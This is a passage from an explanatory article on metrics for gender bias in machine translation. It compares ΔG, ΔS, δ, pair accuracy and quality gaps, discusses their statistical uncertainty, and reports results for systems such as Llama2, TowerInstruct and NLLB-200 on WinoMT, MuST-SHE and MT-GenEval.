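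In general, if *m* and *f* are the two accuracies and *g* is the gap between them, then with equal numbers of sentences and no unknown outputs

ΔG = 2*g*(2 − *m* − *f*) / (4 − *g*²)

The term in brackets is the sum of the two error rates, so ΔG shrinks as a system improves, even if the accuracy gap stays the same. With accuracies of 100% and 80%, the gap is still 20 points but ΔG is only 2. A strong system can therefore have a low ΔG and still have a noticeably higher error rate for women.

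Papers also define ΔG differently. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2023) defines it as the plain accuracy difference. In the example above, that definition gives a ΔG of 20, while WinoMT's gives 6.1, so readers can't compare the two without checking the definition.

The measure for stereotypes is ΔS:

ΔS = pro-stereotypical accuracy − anti-stereotypical accuracy

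Stanovsky and colleagues describe ΔS as a difference in F1, but Kappl points out that their published code uses accuracy. Saunders and Byrne also define ΔS with accuracy, and add that large negative values of ΔG or ΔS are as undesirable as large positive ones, because negative values mean a bias towards feminine or anti-stereotypical translations, respectively.

For MuST-SHE, Bentivogli and colleagues subtract the score on the swapped reference from the score on the correct one:

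correct-minus-wrong difference = (*C* − *W*) / (*C* + *W* + *N*)

The accuracy difference is calculated separately for masculine and feminine words. If it is negative for feminine words, the system uses masculine forms more often than feminine ones where the feminine is right. The same subtraction works with BLEU, but the differences are small because only about 2,000 of MuST-SHE's 30,000 words are annotated for gender. On the Italian data, the direct system and the basic cascade had the same BLEU difference, 1.8 points. Their accuracy differences were 26.9 points for the direct system and 23.6 for the cascade, a real difference in the output that BLEU did not show.

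Cabrera and Niehues use a ratio:

δ = 1 − min(*m*, *f*) / max(*m*, *f*)

Here *m* and *f* are accuracies over all annotated words. δ is 0 when they are equal and 1 when one of them is zero. Because δ is a ratio, it can rank results differently from the gap. Cabrera and Niehues translated between French and Italian through a third language. For words about people other than the speaker, translated through English, accuracy was 58.3% for masculine words and 39.8% for feminine words, a gap of 18.5 points and a δ of 0.32. For speakers describing themselves, translated through Spanish, the accuracies were 45.7% and 29.4%. The gap is smaller, at 16.3 points, but δ is larger, at 0.36, because both accuracies are lower.

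δ also doesn't show which gender did worse. And since it can't be negative, chance differences always push it up and never cancel out across several tests.

### Four invented systems

Suppose a test has 100 masculine and 100 feminine sentences, and half of each set is pro-stereotypical. One system always uses the masculine, one picks either gender with equal probability, one always follows the stereotype, and one is always correct. The table shows their expected results, with δ calculated from the expected accuracies.

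| System | Masculine accuracy | Feminine accuracy | Gender gap | ΔG | ΔS | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always masculine | 100% | 0% | 100 | 66.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-flipping | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotype-following | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The always-masculine system produces 200 masculine outputs, and 100 of them are correct. Its masculine precision is 50% and its masculine recall is 100%, so its masculine F1 is 66.7%. Its feminine F1 is zero, so ΔG is 66.7. No system can have a higher ΔG on this test unless some of its outputs have no detectable gender.

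The other three systems all have an expected gap of zero, although only one of them translates well. The stereotype-following system gets every male carpenter and female secretary right and every female carpenter and male secretary wrong. Its errors are split evenly between men and women, so they cancel out in the gap. ΔS reveals this system, but readers need the accuracies to distinguish the coin-flipper from the perfect system.

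Microsoft's German system in 2019 is a real example. Stanovsky and colleagues measured a ΔG of 0.0 but a ΔS of 30.2. Of the four commercial systems they tested in German, it had the highest accuracy (74.1%) and the lowest ΔG, but also by far the highest ΔS. Someone who looked only at ΔG would have called it unbiased. SYSTRAN's Arabic system was closer to the always-masculine case, with an accuracy of 47.0%, a ΔG of 49.4 and a ΔS of 5.3.

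Both tendencies are easier to see in four separate accuracies. Manna and colleagues' March 2026 results for Italian allow this comparison:

| | Llama2 | TowerInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men in stereotypically male jobs | 90.2% | 86.5% |
| Men in stereotypically female jobs | 70.2% | 58.4% |
| Women in stereotypically female jobs | 39.5% | 65.4% |
| Women in stereotypically male jobs | 9.9% | 40.9% |

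Across WinoMT, the further training reduced the gender gap from 57.5 points to 20.9, but ΔS barely changed, from 24.7 to 26.2. The model became much less likely to default to the masculine, but stereotypes made about as much difference as before. Part of the reduction in the gap came from worse results for men, whose accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.9%. The gap can shrink because accuracy rises for women or falls for men, which is another reason to report both accuracies with it.

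### Which words to count

The gap can change considerably depending on whether accuracy is calculated over all annotated words or only over covered words. Bentivogli and colleagues' direct English–Italian system from 2020 gave these results on MuST-SHE. The coverage and the accuracy over covered words are calculated from their figures.

| | Masculine words | Feminine words | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
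| Correct gender, share of all annotated words | 51.3% | 34.2% | 17.1 |
| Wrong gender, share of all annotated words | 9.6% | 24.0% | −14.4 |
| Coverage | 60.9% | 58.2% | 2.7 |
| Accuracy over covered words | 84.2% | 58.8% | 25.5 |
| Correct minus wrong | 41.7 | 10.2 | 31.5 |

(The 25.5 comes from the unrounded accuracies.)

The gap for the same output is therefore 17.1 points over all annotated words, 25.5 over covered words, and 31.5 if one correct-minus-wrong difference is subtracted from the other. All three are calculated correctly. The gap over all annotated words is smaller than the gap over covered words because it includes missing words as failures, which lowers both accuracies and brings them closer together, while scoring over covered words leaves missing words out.

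Gender bias is better measured on covered words alone, since Gaido and colleagues found that most missing words came from acceptable translations. But this assumes that the system handles gender about as well in the missing words as in the covered ones, and around 40% of the annotated words are missing here. If every missing feminine word had an equivalent in the right gender and every missing masculine word had one in the wrong gender, the gap would favor women by 24.7 points. In the opposite case, it would favor men by 56.2 points. Neither extreme is likely, but readers need to know the coverage to judge how much of the output a reported gap describes.

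The choice of denominator has less effect on δ, which is 0.33 over all annotated words and 0.30 over covered words. If coverage were the same for both genders, it would cancel out of the ratio and δ would not change. This is an advantage of the ratio when researchers compare systems with different vocabularies.

A system's coverage can also change without any change in how it treats gender. If a system began to write "mi paralizzò" in place of a gendered phrase, its coverage would fall, and so would its accuracy over all annotated words, even though it had avoided a possible error. The rewording would not directly affect its accuracy over covered words.

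### How much of a gap could be chance?

A test set is a sample of the sentences that researchers could have used, and another sample would give a slightly different gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for language model tests. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent sentences, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For the gap between two independent sets of sentences, the standard error is √(SE*m*² + SE*f*²), where SE*m* and SE*f* belong to the masculine and feminine accuracies. The coin-flipping system has a standard error of 5 points for each gender and about 7 for the gap. About one time in twenty, it would show a gap of more than 14 points in one direction or the other, even though it has no preference.

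Small test sets make small gaps hard to interpret. Kappl's German test has 121 pro-stereotypical and 121 anti-stereotypical sentences, so one sentence changes the score on either set by about 0.8 points. GPT-4o-mini's ΔS of −0.8 in Spanish therefore amounts to about one sentence.

Ethayarajh (*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, 2020) argued that even WinoBias was too small to establish anything but severe bias. WinoBias has 3,160 sentences, so a gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical accuracy would have to be at least 9.75 points to count as bias with 95% confidence. A test would need 11,903 sentences for a 5-point gap to count.

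These figures are pessimistic because Ethayarajh assumed the largest possible variance, which in this set-up would occur only if a system got every sentence wrong. For a system with a 25% error rate, the same formula gives about 3,050 sentences for a 5-point gap, slightly fewer than WinoBias has. The general warning still applies to smaller sets, such as the 300 pairs per language in MT-GenEval.

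The formula for independent sets is wrong for swapped pairs, because the two members share almost all their words. If a sentence has an unusual occupation or a confusing structure, the system may fail on both versions. Miller gives a formula for paired results, which he applies to two models answering the same questions. It works equally well for one system translating two versions of a sentence:

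SE of the gap = √(SE*m*² + SE*f*² − 2*r* × SE*m* × SE*f*)

Here *r* is the correlation between success on the masculine version and success on the feminine version. Suppose a system translates 300 pairs with these results:

| | Feminine version right | Feminine version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masculine version right | 201 | 39 |
| Masculine version wrong | 9 | 51 |

Masculine accuracy is 80% and feminine accuracy is 70%, so the gap is 10 points. The gap's margin of error is plus or minus 6.9 points if the masculine and feminine sentences are treated as independent sets, but only 4.4 points if they are treated as pairs. Pairing reduces the margin because the system tends to get both sentences in a pair right or both wrong.

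Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty, because two models usually do badly on the same questions. The scores on the two gender versions of a sentence, however, can be negatively correlated. The stereotype-following system, for example, always gets one version right and the other wrong.

Manna and colleagues' March 2026 results show a milder form of this. Llama2's accuracy averages 80.2% on the masculine sentences in the pairs and 24.7% on the feminine ones. If the two results in a pair were independent, both would be right in about 20% of pairs, but the actual share was 13.1%. With 1,582 pairs, the correct margin of error for the gap is about 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 if the pairing is ignored. Researchers should use the paired formula even when it gives a wider margin, because the unpaired formula gives the wrong one.

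McNemar's test is a simple way to check whether a gap between pairs could be chance. It uses only the pairs in which one member is right and the other wrong. If *b* is the number with only the masculine right and *c* the number with only the feminine right, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

In the example with 300 pairs, this is (39 − 9)² / 48, or 18.75. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the system treated both genders equally. The 252 pairs in which both versions are right or both are wrong don't affect the result, because they favour neither gender.

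*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) uses McNemar's test to compare how often a system translates gender correctly before and after an attempt to reduce its bias. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), a study of gender bias in automatic quality scores, compares error rates for the two genders with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of whole pairs and recalculates the result.

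By contrast, *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) uses a chi-square test of independence on translations of 70,686 sentences. The test treats each sentence as a separate observation, although many are WinoBias templates with different adjectives added.

Pairing doesn't solve the problem of repeated material, because the 1,582 WinoMT pairs cover only 40 occupations, with about 40 pairs for each. Manna and colleagues found that Llama2 and TowerBase, the version between Llama2 and TowerInstruct, never translated "mechanic" as the feminine "la meccanica". One missing word can therefore cause dozens of errors. In the extreme case, if all pairs with the same occupation had the same result, the test would contain only 40 independent observations, and the margin of error for Llama2's gap would be about 21 points.

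The remedy is to treat each occupation as a cluster. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors and found that they were three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Researchers can also use a bootstrap that draws whole clusters, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. If they run a language model several times on each sentence, the repeated translations also belong in the same cluster, since they aren't new sentences.

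The gap on MuST-SHE needs an unpaired test, because the masculine and feminine words come from different segments. The Italian part has 1,940 annotated words. If about half are masculine, the direct system's 17.1-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 4.3 points. The true margin is larger, because words in the same segment often have to agree in gender and each speaker may contribute several segments. A bootstrap that resamples whole speakers would account for both.

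## Does the system use the gender cue or guess?

A system can get a person's gender right without using the gender cue. In July 2026, Manna and colleagues had ChatGPT translate two English sentences into Italian. In one, a cook makes soup for a housekeeper "because she helped clean the room", and the other uses "he" instead. ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante" both times. Under ordinary accuracy, the translation of the "she" sentence counts as correct, even though ChatGPT used the same word for "he". A masculine default also counts as correct whenever the person is a man.

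Pair accuracy removes this credit, because it counts a swapped pair as correct only if both translations have the right gender. A system that writes "la governante" twice gets no credit for the pair. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed the same rule for language tests in general: a model passes a set of nearly identical items only if it answers all of them correctly. Currey and colleagues used it for MT-GenEval in 2022, to reward systems that predict gender from the input "rather than randomly guessing". In 2025, Manna and colleagues applied it to the WinoMT pairs and named it Minimal Pair Accuracy.

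### The range that two accuracies allow

Let *p* be a system's accuracy on the pro-stereotypical members of the pairs and *a* its accuracy on the anti-stereotypical members. A pair counts as correct only if both members are right, so pair accuracy cannot be higher than either *p* or *a*.

The lowest possible value comes from counting errors. A share 1 − *p* of the pairs has an error in the pro-stereotypical member, and a share 1 − *a* has one in the anti-stereotypical member. If these errors never fall in the same pair, they spoil (1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*) of the pairs, and the rest, *p* + *a* − 1, are right. If the errors overlap, more pairs are right. Therefore

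max(0, *p* + *a* − 1) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(*p*, *a*)

Johnson and Marasović derived similar limits from a single overall accuracy in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023). Using *p* and *a* separately gives a tighter upper limit when they differ.

The table applies the formula to the English–Italian results that Manna and colleagues published in 2025 and March 2026. OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART are dedicated translation models, and the other three are language models. The "if unrelated" column is *p* × *a*, the pair accuracy expected if success on one member of a pair were unrelated to success on the other.

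| System | *p* | *a* | Possible range | If unrelated | Actual pair accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS-MT | 55.7% | 34.2% | 0–34.2% | 19.0% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 74.9% | 47.3% | 22.2–47.3% | 35.4% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 76.6% | 54.0% | 30.6–54.0% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama2 | 64.8% | 40.1% | 4.9–40.1% | 26.0% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 65.2% | 36.6% | 1.8–36.6% | 23.9% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.9% | 49.7% | 25.6–49.7% | 37.7% | 36.7% |

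All six results fall inside their ranges and below *p* × *a*, as they would if the systems tended to give both members the same gender. The gap is large for OPUS-MT, Llama2 and TowerBase, but only one point for TowerInstruct.

The split among the remaining pairs can also be calculated from the three published numbers. OPUS-MT got both members right in 6.1% of pairs, only the pro-stereotypical member in 49.6%, only the anti-stereotypical member in 28.1%, and neither in 16.2%. Stereotyping can't explain the 28.1%. Nearly all of those pairs involve stereotypically female jobs, where OPUS-MT got "he" right and "she" wrong, as it would if it defaulted to the masculine.

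Pair accuracy is hard to interpret without the accuracy on single items. In an example from outside translation, Johnson and Marasović describe two models with almost the same pair accuracy, 17.3% and 17.6%, although the first got 55.3% of single items right and the second only 40.1%. If each model's correct answers had fallen at random, the first would almost certainly have got more pairs fully right than it did, and the second would probably have got fewer.

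### Pair accuracy of the four invented systems

Suppose the 200 sentences given to the four invented systems form 100 swapped pairs. Their expected results are:

| System | *p* | *a* | Possible range | Pair accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always masculine | 50% | 50% | 0–50% | 0% |
| Coin-flipping | 50% | 50% | 0–50% | 25% |
| Stereotype-following | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

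The coin-flipping system gets a quarter of the pairs right by luck, more than OPUS-MT, Llama2 or TowerBase, even though it ignores the pronoun. A system that ignores the pronoun can score anywhere from 0% to about 25%, depending on how randomly it picks a gender, so a score in that range is weak evidence that a system uses the cue.

If a system always gives the same output for the same input, as in Manna and colleagues' November 2026 experiments, any difference between the two translations in a pair must come from the pronoun. But the pronoun can have the wrong effect, producing a feminine form for "he" and a masculine form for "she". The coin-flipping system reverses a quarter of its pairs in this way and gets another quarter right. To help interpret a low score, researchers could subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which would give the coin-flipping system zero. The published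 figures don't allow this, because they count reversed pairs together with other failures.

### What the system assumes when there is no cue

In a March 2026 study, Manna and colleagues combined pair accuracy with a measure they call Prior Bias. It is the split between masculine and feminine occupation words in Italian translations of the "they" version of the WinoMT sentences, leaving out words whose gender the software couldn't detect.

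The researchers tested Llama2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct, which have the same architecture and each have seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). TowerBase is Llama2 trained further on ordinary text and translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, here meaning training on examples of translation tasks and good responses. The researchers gave each model a plain request to translate, with no sample translations.

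| Model | Masculine accuracy | Feminine accuracy | Pair accuracy | Masculine share with "they" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

The additional text made almost no difference, so the improvement came with instruction tuning. At that stage, feminine accuracy rose by 29.4 points and masculine accuracy fell by 5.5, so about a sixth of the reduction in the gender gap came from lower masculine accuracy.

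Part of that loss may be an artefact of the scoring. The share of outputs with no detectable gender rose from 10.3% to 12.8%, and if all the extra cases were sentences about men, they would account for nearly all of it. But accuracy fell by 6.3 points for men in stereotypically female jobs and by only 2.0 points for men in stereotypically male ones. This difference suggests the model did begin to use feminine forms for some men.

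A change in the gap alone doesn't show whether a system is using pronouns better or just using feminine forms more often. A system that ignored pronouns and used the feminine more often would gain accuracy for women and lose about as much for men, but its pair accuracy would not improve. TowerInstruct's pair accuracy tripled, so it must have started using the pronoun more.

Comparison with the "they" sentences gives a rough estimate of the effect of "she". If undetected outputs are equally common with every pronoun, Llama2 used a feminine form in about 26% of the sentences with "she" and 15% of those with "they". For TowerInstruct, the figures are about 60% and 25%. The effect of "she" therefore grew from about 11 percentage points in Llama2 to 35 in TowerInstruct.

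The improvement was also greatest where the older models were weakest, on pairs with stereotypically male jobs, which make up about half of the total. Based on the published breakdown of correct pairs, Llama2 got both sentences right in about 7% of these pairs, compared with 19% of the pairs with stereotypically female jobs. For TowerInstruct, the figures were 36% and 37%.

These are small models of an older generation (Llama2 dates from 2023), so their scores are weak evidence of how often the largest models of late 2026 make such mistakes. They are useful mainly for comparing stages of training, because they share one design.

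### A strong default in a system that follows pronouns

In November 2026, Manna and colleagues repeated the measurements in four target languages and added three models with nine billion parameters each: Gemma2, a general-purpose model from Google, and two versions of it tuned for translation, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus.

| Model | Pair accuracy: Italian | Spanish | French | German | Masculine share with "they" |
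| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2 | 12.9% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 81–87% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 46.5% | 73–78% |
| Gemma2 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 10.4% | 23.9% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 69–78% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 87.0% | 70.5% | 79.9% | 89–93% |

Tuning for translation raised pair accuracy in every case. It didn't always weaken the masculine default, though the March results had suggested it might. TowerPlus had the highest pair accuracy in all four languages and also the strongest masculine default. In Spanish, it got both members right in 87.0% of pairs, but it used masculine forms for 92.8% of the people in the "they" sentences. High pair accuracy is therefore not evidence that a system treats women and men equally when the text leaves the gender open.

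Other research supports this separation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) sampled 128 translations of each WinoMT sentence from two older translation systems. When the source contained "he" or "she", the Spanish and French translations had the right gender more often than the Ukrainian and Russian ones. A system that is unsure of the gender should vary its translations more, but the Spanish and French translations varied less for "they" than for "he" or "she". *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, also reports that two language models mostly chose the masculine when the English didn't specify a person's gender.

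### Removing the parts that respond to pronouns

Pair accuracy shows that changing the pronoun changes the output, but not how the model uses the pronoun. To find out, researchers have examined attention heads, the components that let a model use other words in the text as it processes or writes each word. *A Tale of Pronouns* (2023) found that translation models gave the source pronoun 14% less weight when they mistranslated references to women than when they translated them correctly, with no such difference for men.

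A correlation like this doesn't show that the weight on the pronoun causes the right translation, and the March 2026 study gives a reason to doubt that it does. The two heads in Llama2 that responded most to "she" gave it 11% and 12% of their attention. The same heads in TowerBase gave it 17% and 16%, but TowerBase's translations were no better.

The November study therefore tested the effect of switching off attention heads. For each of the three translation-tuned models, Manna and colleagues ranked the heads by how much attention they gave the pronoun while the model wrote the occupation and its article. They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads, up to 20, to zero and checked which article the model now preferred, such as "la" or "il" in Italian. They used only pairs that the model had originally translated correctly. They left out German because an article's form doesn't always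 identify its gender ("der" is masculine in some grammatical cases and feminine in others).

The table shows how often the preferred article switched to the wrong gender. The ranges cover Italian, French and Spanish.

| Model | Heads switched off | Feminine to masculine | Masculine to feminine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TowerInstruct | 4–6 of 1,024 | 74–79% | 4–10% |
| GemmaX2 | 12–17 of 672 | 50–52% | 5–8% |
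| TowerPlus | 7–16 of 672 | 19–28% | 0.6–1.4% |

Switching off up to 20 heads chosen at random had almost no effect, so general damage to the model can't explain the result. The selected heads help produce the feminine forms. Without them, the models mostly use the masculine, though stereotypes also affect the choice. In GemmaX2's Italian output, 70% of the articles for women in stereotypically male jobs switched to the masculine, compared with 31% for women in stereotypically female jobs.

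Manna and colleagues didn't recalculate pair accuracy or Prior Bias after the intervention, but the switching rates put bounds on pair accuracy for the selected pairs, all of which were right beforehand. For TowerInstruct in Italian, 74.3% of the feminine articles and 9.5% of the masculine ones switched, so between 16.2% and 25.7% of the pairs would still have the right article in both members, depending on how often both articles in a pair switched. For TowerPlus, the range is 72.2% to 72.8%. These figures cover only the article that the model preferred, because the researchers didn't score complete new translations.

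The masculine forms survived without the heads, as they would if the model used the masculine by default. A model may therefore translate both sentences in a pair correctly by responding to "she" and hardly using "he" at all. Manna and colleagues caution that the masculine could instead depend on other parts of the model, and that their ranking misses heads that receive information about the pronoun indirectly. TowerPlus kept most of its feminine articles, so it probably gets information about the pronoun in other ways. The intervention also can't explain why a model fails on a pair, because the researchers tested only pairs that the model had translated correctly.

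### When a good translation fails the test

The both-correct rule is too strict where the language has no usable second form. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of Russian, where the feminine word for a doctor, "vrachikha", is rude, so speakers use the masculine "vrach" for women too. A writer can mark the woman's gender on the verb instead. One of the systems they tested did this for a courier, using a masculine noun with the feminine form of "thanked". Software that checks only the noun marks this as wrong, so the pair fails even if both translations are good. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out such occupations or checking the verb as well.

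Undetected gender lowers pair accuracy further, because a pair fails if the software misses the gender in either output. If the software misses 12.8% of outputs, as it did for TowerInstruct, and the misses are independent, even a perfect system would score only 76%. If the missed outputs were as accurate as the rest, TowerInstruct's true pair accuracy would be about 48% with independent misses, compared with the measured 36.7%. It would be about 42% if the software always missed both members of a pair together. Llama2's 13.1% would rise to no more than 16%, so the difference between the two models would remain.

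*Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) reports that the standard software failed to determine the gender in 10% to 15% of Czech and Polish translations, and that lists of common translations for each occupation greatly reduced these failures. *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (2021) labels such outputs "inconclusive" rather than wrong. Researchers could do the same for swapped pairs and calculate pair accuracy only over those in which both genders are detectable, as long as they also report how many pairs they left out.

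Misread genders can also make a wrong pair count as right. This happens if a system uses the masculine in both translations and the software labels the second one feminine. It should be uncommon, because the two translations are usually almost identical and the software would tend to make the same mistake in both. But it is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a score as low as OPUS-MT's 6.1%.

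A failed pair also doesn't prove that the pronoun had no effect. When a mechanic was referred to as "she", Staliūnaitė and colleagues found feminine forms in 43 of 128 sampled Spanish translations from OPUS-MT. They found none when the pronoun was "they". The pronoun clearly mattered, but the masculine was still about twice as likely as the feminine, so a system that outputs only its most likely translation would probably fail the pair. Low pair accuracy shows only that the pronoun seldom decides the gender.

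MT-GenEval's scoring has the opposite problem of being too lenient, since it misses wrong-gender synonyms. Currey and colleagues trained four systems for each of three languages and tested them on the 300 pairs:

| Training data | German | French | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 71.0% | 63.0% | 79.7% |
| With neighbouring sentences | 71.0% | 63.0% | 80.7% |
| With gender-balanced data | 70.3% | 72.0% | 87.0% |
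| With both additions | 76.0% | 75.3% | 91.0% |

With the gender-balanced data, the system got 27 more pairs right in French and also improved in Russian, but it got two fewer right in German. Adding neighbouring sentences made almost no difference by itself, but combining them with the balanced data improved results in all three languages. Currey and colleagues found this surprising because the test sentences already contain the gender cue. They suggest that the extra text may act as noise that keeps a system from fitting its training data too closely.

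These scores are not comparable with those on the WinoMT pairs, though most are much higher. MT-GenEval counts an output as right if the software can't detect its gender, while WinoMT counts it as wrong. MT-GenEval's Wikipedia sentences also often contain several gender cues, whereas a WinoMT sentence has only one, a pronoun.

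## Does the rest of the translation get worse when the gender is swapped?

A system can get a woman's gender right and still translate the rest of her sentence worse than it would for a man. Accuracy scores don't detect this because they count only gendered words. Tests from 2022 to 2024 suggest this happens, but their largest figures also include gender errors, and some of the metrics are themselves gender-biased.

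Currey and colleagues looked for the difference in the 300 swapped pairs of MT-GenEval, whose two references are identical apart from gender. They compared each output with the reference for its own gender and defined

quality gap = BLEU on masculine inputs − BLEU on feminine inputs

In 2022 they measured this gap for three commercial systems, which they did not name.

| Translation from English into | Quality gap, lowest to highest of the three systems |
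| --- | --- |
| Russian | 12.9–15.3 |
| Portuguese | 12.3–13.2 |
| German | 12.3–13.0 |
| Spanish | 11.0–11.3 |
| French | 9.2–11.0 |
| Italian | 9.0–9.2 |
| Hindi | 6.0–7.5 |
| Arabic | 0.2–0.4 |

The average gap was 9.6 points in favor of masculine inputs. The three systems had similar gaps in each language, so the cause is probably something they shared, such as similar training data, or something in the test.

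To check whether a reader could see the gap, Currey and colleagues selected the German translations with the most extreme BLEU differences in each direction, and one native speaker compared the two versions. In most cases, the quality also differed in parts of the sentence unrelated to gender. The differences were much larger when the masculine version was better.

This check shows that such differences exist, but not how common they are, because it covered only the most extreme sentences. That selection may also explain some of the asymmetry, since with an average gap of about 13 points, the most extreme pairs on the masculine side probably had larger BLEU differences than those on the feminine side.

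Currey and colleagues also give an example from one of their own research models, trained on gender-balanced data and neighbouring sentences. The source was "We had to repair our relationship because I wanted my mother back", with "father" in the other version. For "father", the model produced "weil ich meinen Vater wollte" (because I wanted my father), which only leaves out "back". For "mother", it produced "weil ich meine Mutter pflegte" (because I took care of my mother), which changes the meaning. Both translations have the right gender, so this pair would pass a test of gender accuracy.

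### Gender errors also lower BLEU

The quality gap partly repeats the accuracy gap, because a wrong gender ending is also a mismatch with the reference. BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words, so one wrong word breaks several matches. In a 20-word translation that is otherwise identical to the reference, a wrong ending in the middle affects one of the 20 words, two of the 19 pairs, three of the 18 triples and four of the 17 four-word sequences, which lowers BLEU from 100 to about 86.

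Suppose a system ignored "she" and "he" and produced the same masculine German sentence for both. The rest of the translation would then be equally good in both cases, but the quality gap could still be large because only the masculine reference would match the gendered words.

One way to separate the two effects is to calculate the gap only on pairs in which both outputs have the right gender. But this removes the sentences where the system had trouble with gender, and the system may have translated the rest of those sentences badly too.

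They could also score every output against both references and keep the higher score. A translation that used the masculine throughout for a woman would then lose no points for gender, so any remaining gap would come mostly from the other words. A translation that mixed masculine and feminine forms would still lose some points. A third option is to hide the gendered words and ask bilingual readers to rate the rest, preferably on a random sample of pairs.

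The Arabic result also needs this kind of analysis, because a gap near zero could mean that the systems translated both versions equally well or that they made about as many errors in each.

### One English sentence scored against two references

Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, used English sentences with no gender cue. The 325 sentences combine three templates, such as "I'm a [descriptor] person", with 118 descriptions of people. Professional linguists translated them into 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where the language required them. The researchers translated the same sentences with NLLB-200, an open model from Meta, and scored each output once against the masculine reference translation and once against the feminine one.

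For "I'm an alcoholic", NLLB-200 produced "Yo soy un alcohólico" in Spanish. This matches the masculine reference, but two of its four words differ from the feminine reference, "Yo soy una alcohólica". The English doesn't show the speaker's gender, so the translation isn't an error. The difference between its scores against the two references measures how strongly the system tends towards one gender. It doesn't measure whether the rest of the sentence is worse for women.

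Across 26 languages, spBLEU scores were on average more than 8 points lower with the feminine references than with the masculine ones. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces so that it works across many languages. Accepting either reference raised the average only 0.7 points above the score with the masculine reference alone, so the feminine references matched little that the masculine ones had missed. Costa-jussà and colleagues think this small improvement came from stereotypes, such as translating "I'm a homemaker" with the feminine "ama de casa".

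Thai was one of two languages in which the feminine references scored slightly higher than the masculine ones. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that the Thai words for "I" may partly explain this. Only men use one of them, while speakers of any gender can use another, which is probably more common. Feminine references that contain the more common word would be easier for a translation to match.

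The average probably understates the tendency in sentences that have two forms. Where a sentence had no masculine or feminine translation, the researchers used a neutral or generic one, so the two references are often the same. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024) extended the data to about six million sentences in eight languages by translating templates, nouns and descriptions separately and combining them with a program. Its gender test used only sentences with both a masculine and a feminine translation, which excludes cases like "soy una persona rica" (I am a wealthy person). NLLB-200 scored 12.2 chrF points higher with the masculine references, averaged over four languages. Some of this gap is due to convention, because a masculine plural can also refer to a mixed group.

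### Two gendered sentences scored against one English reference

Both studies also translated in the opposite direction, into English, which is a better test of whether the rest of the translation gets worse. The Spanish sentences "soy amo de casa" and "soy ama de casa" differ in gender, but "I'm a homemaker" is a good translation of both, and the researchers used the same English reference for each. Most of the English words have no gender, so wrong gender endings can't produce the gap in scores between the two versions.

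NLLB-200 scored 3.8 spBLEU points lower on the feminine sources in the 2023 data and 3.9 chrF points lower in the 2024 data. Costa-jussà and colleagues traced the difference to mistranslations of some feminine sentences. In the 2024 data, where both tests used chrF, the difference when translating into English was about a third as large as the difference between the two references when translating from English.

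The English reference isn't a perfectly neutral standard, however. A system that translated "ama de casa" as "housewife" would lose points for keeping information that the Spanish contains. "Househusband" would lose points too, but systems would probably use it less often because it is a rarer word. Some of the 3.8 points could therefore come from acceptable translations, and the only way to find out how many is to read the outputs.

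The results also vary too much between studies to rank the languages. Arabic had almost no gap in MT-GenEval but the largest gap in both directions in the 2023 study, 26.4 points when translating from English and 24 points when translating into it. The two studies used different systems, sentences and metrics, and the 2023 sentences are short, so each gendered word affects the score more.

### The same tests on speech

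*SeamlessM4T* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's speech and text translation model of that name, applied both tests to audio. The researchers used a text-to-speech program to turn the 325 sentences into recordings in 19 languages, with separate recordings of the masculine and feminine text for every language except English. The program's output varies from run to run, so they repeated the measurements three times and averaged the results.

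The model can produce text or speech. To score speech, the researchers transcribed it first and then calculated chrF on the transcript.

| Direction and output | Feminine | Masculine | Difference relative to the lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out of English, text | 45.0 | 49.9 | 10.9% |
| Out of English, speech | 44.9 | 49.7 | 10.6% |
| Into English, text | 52.4 | 54.3 | 3.7% |
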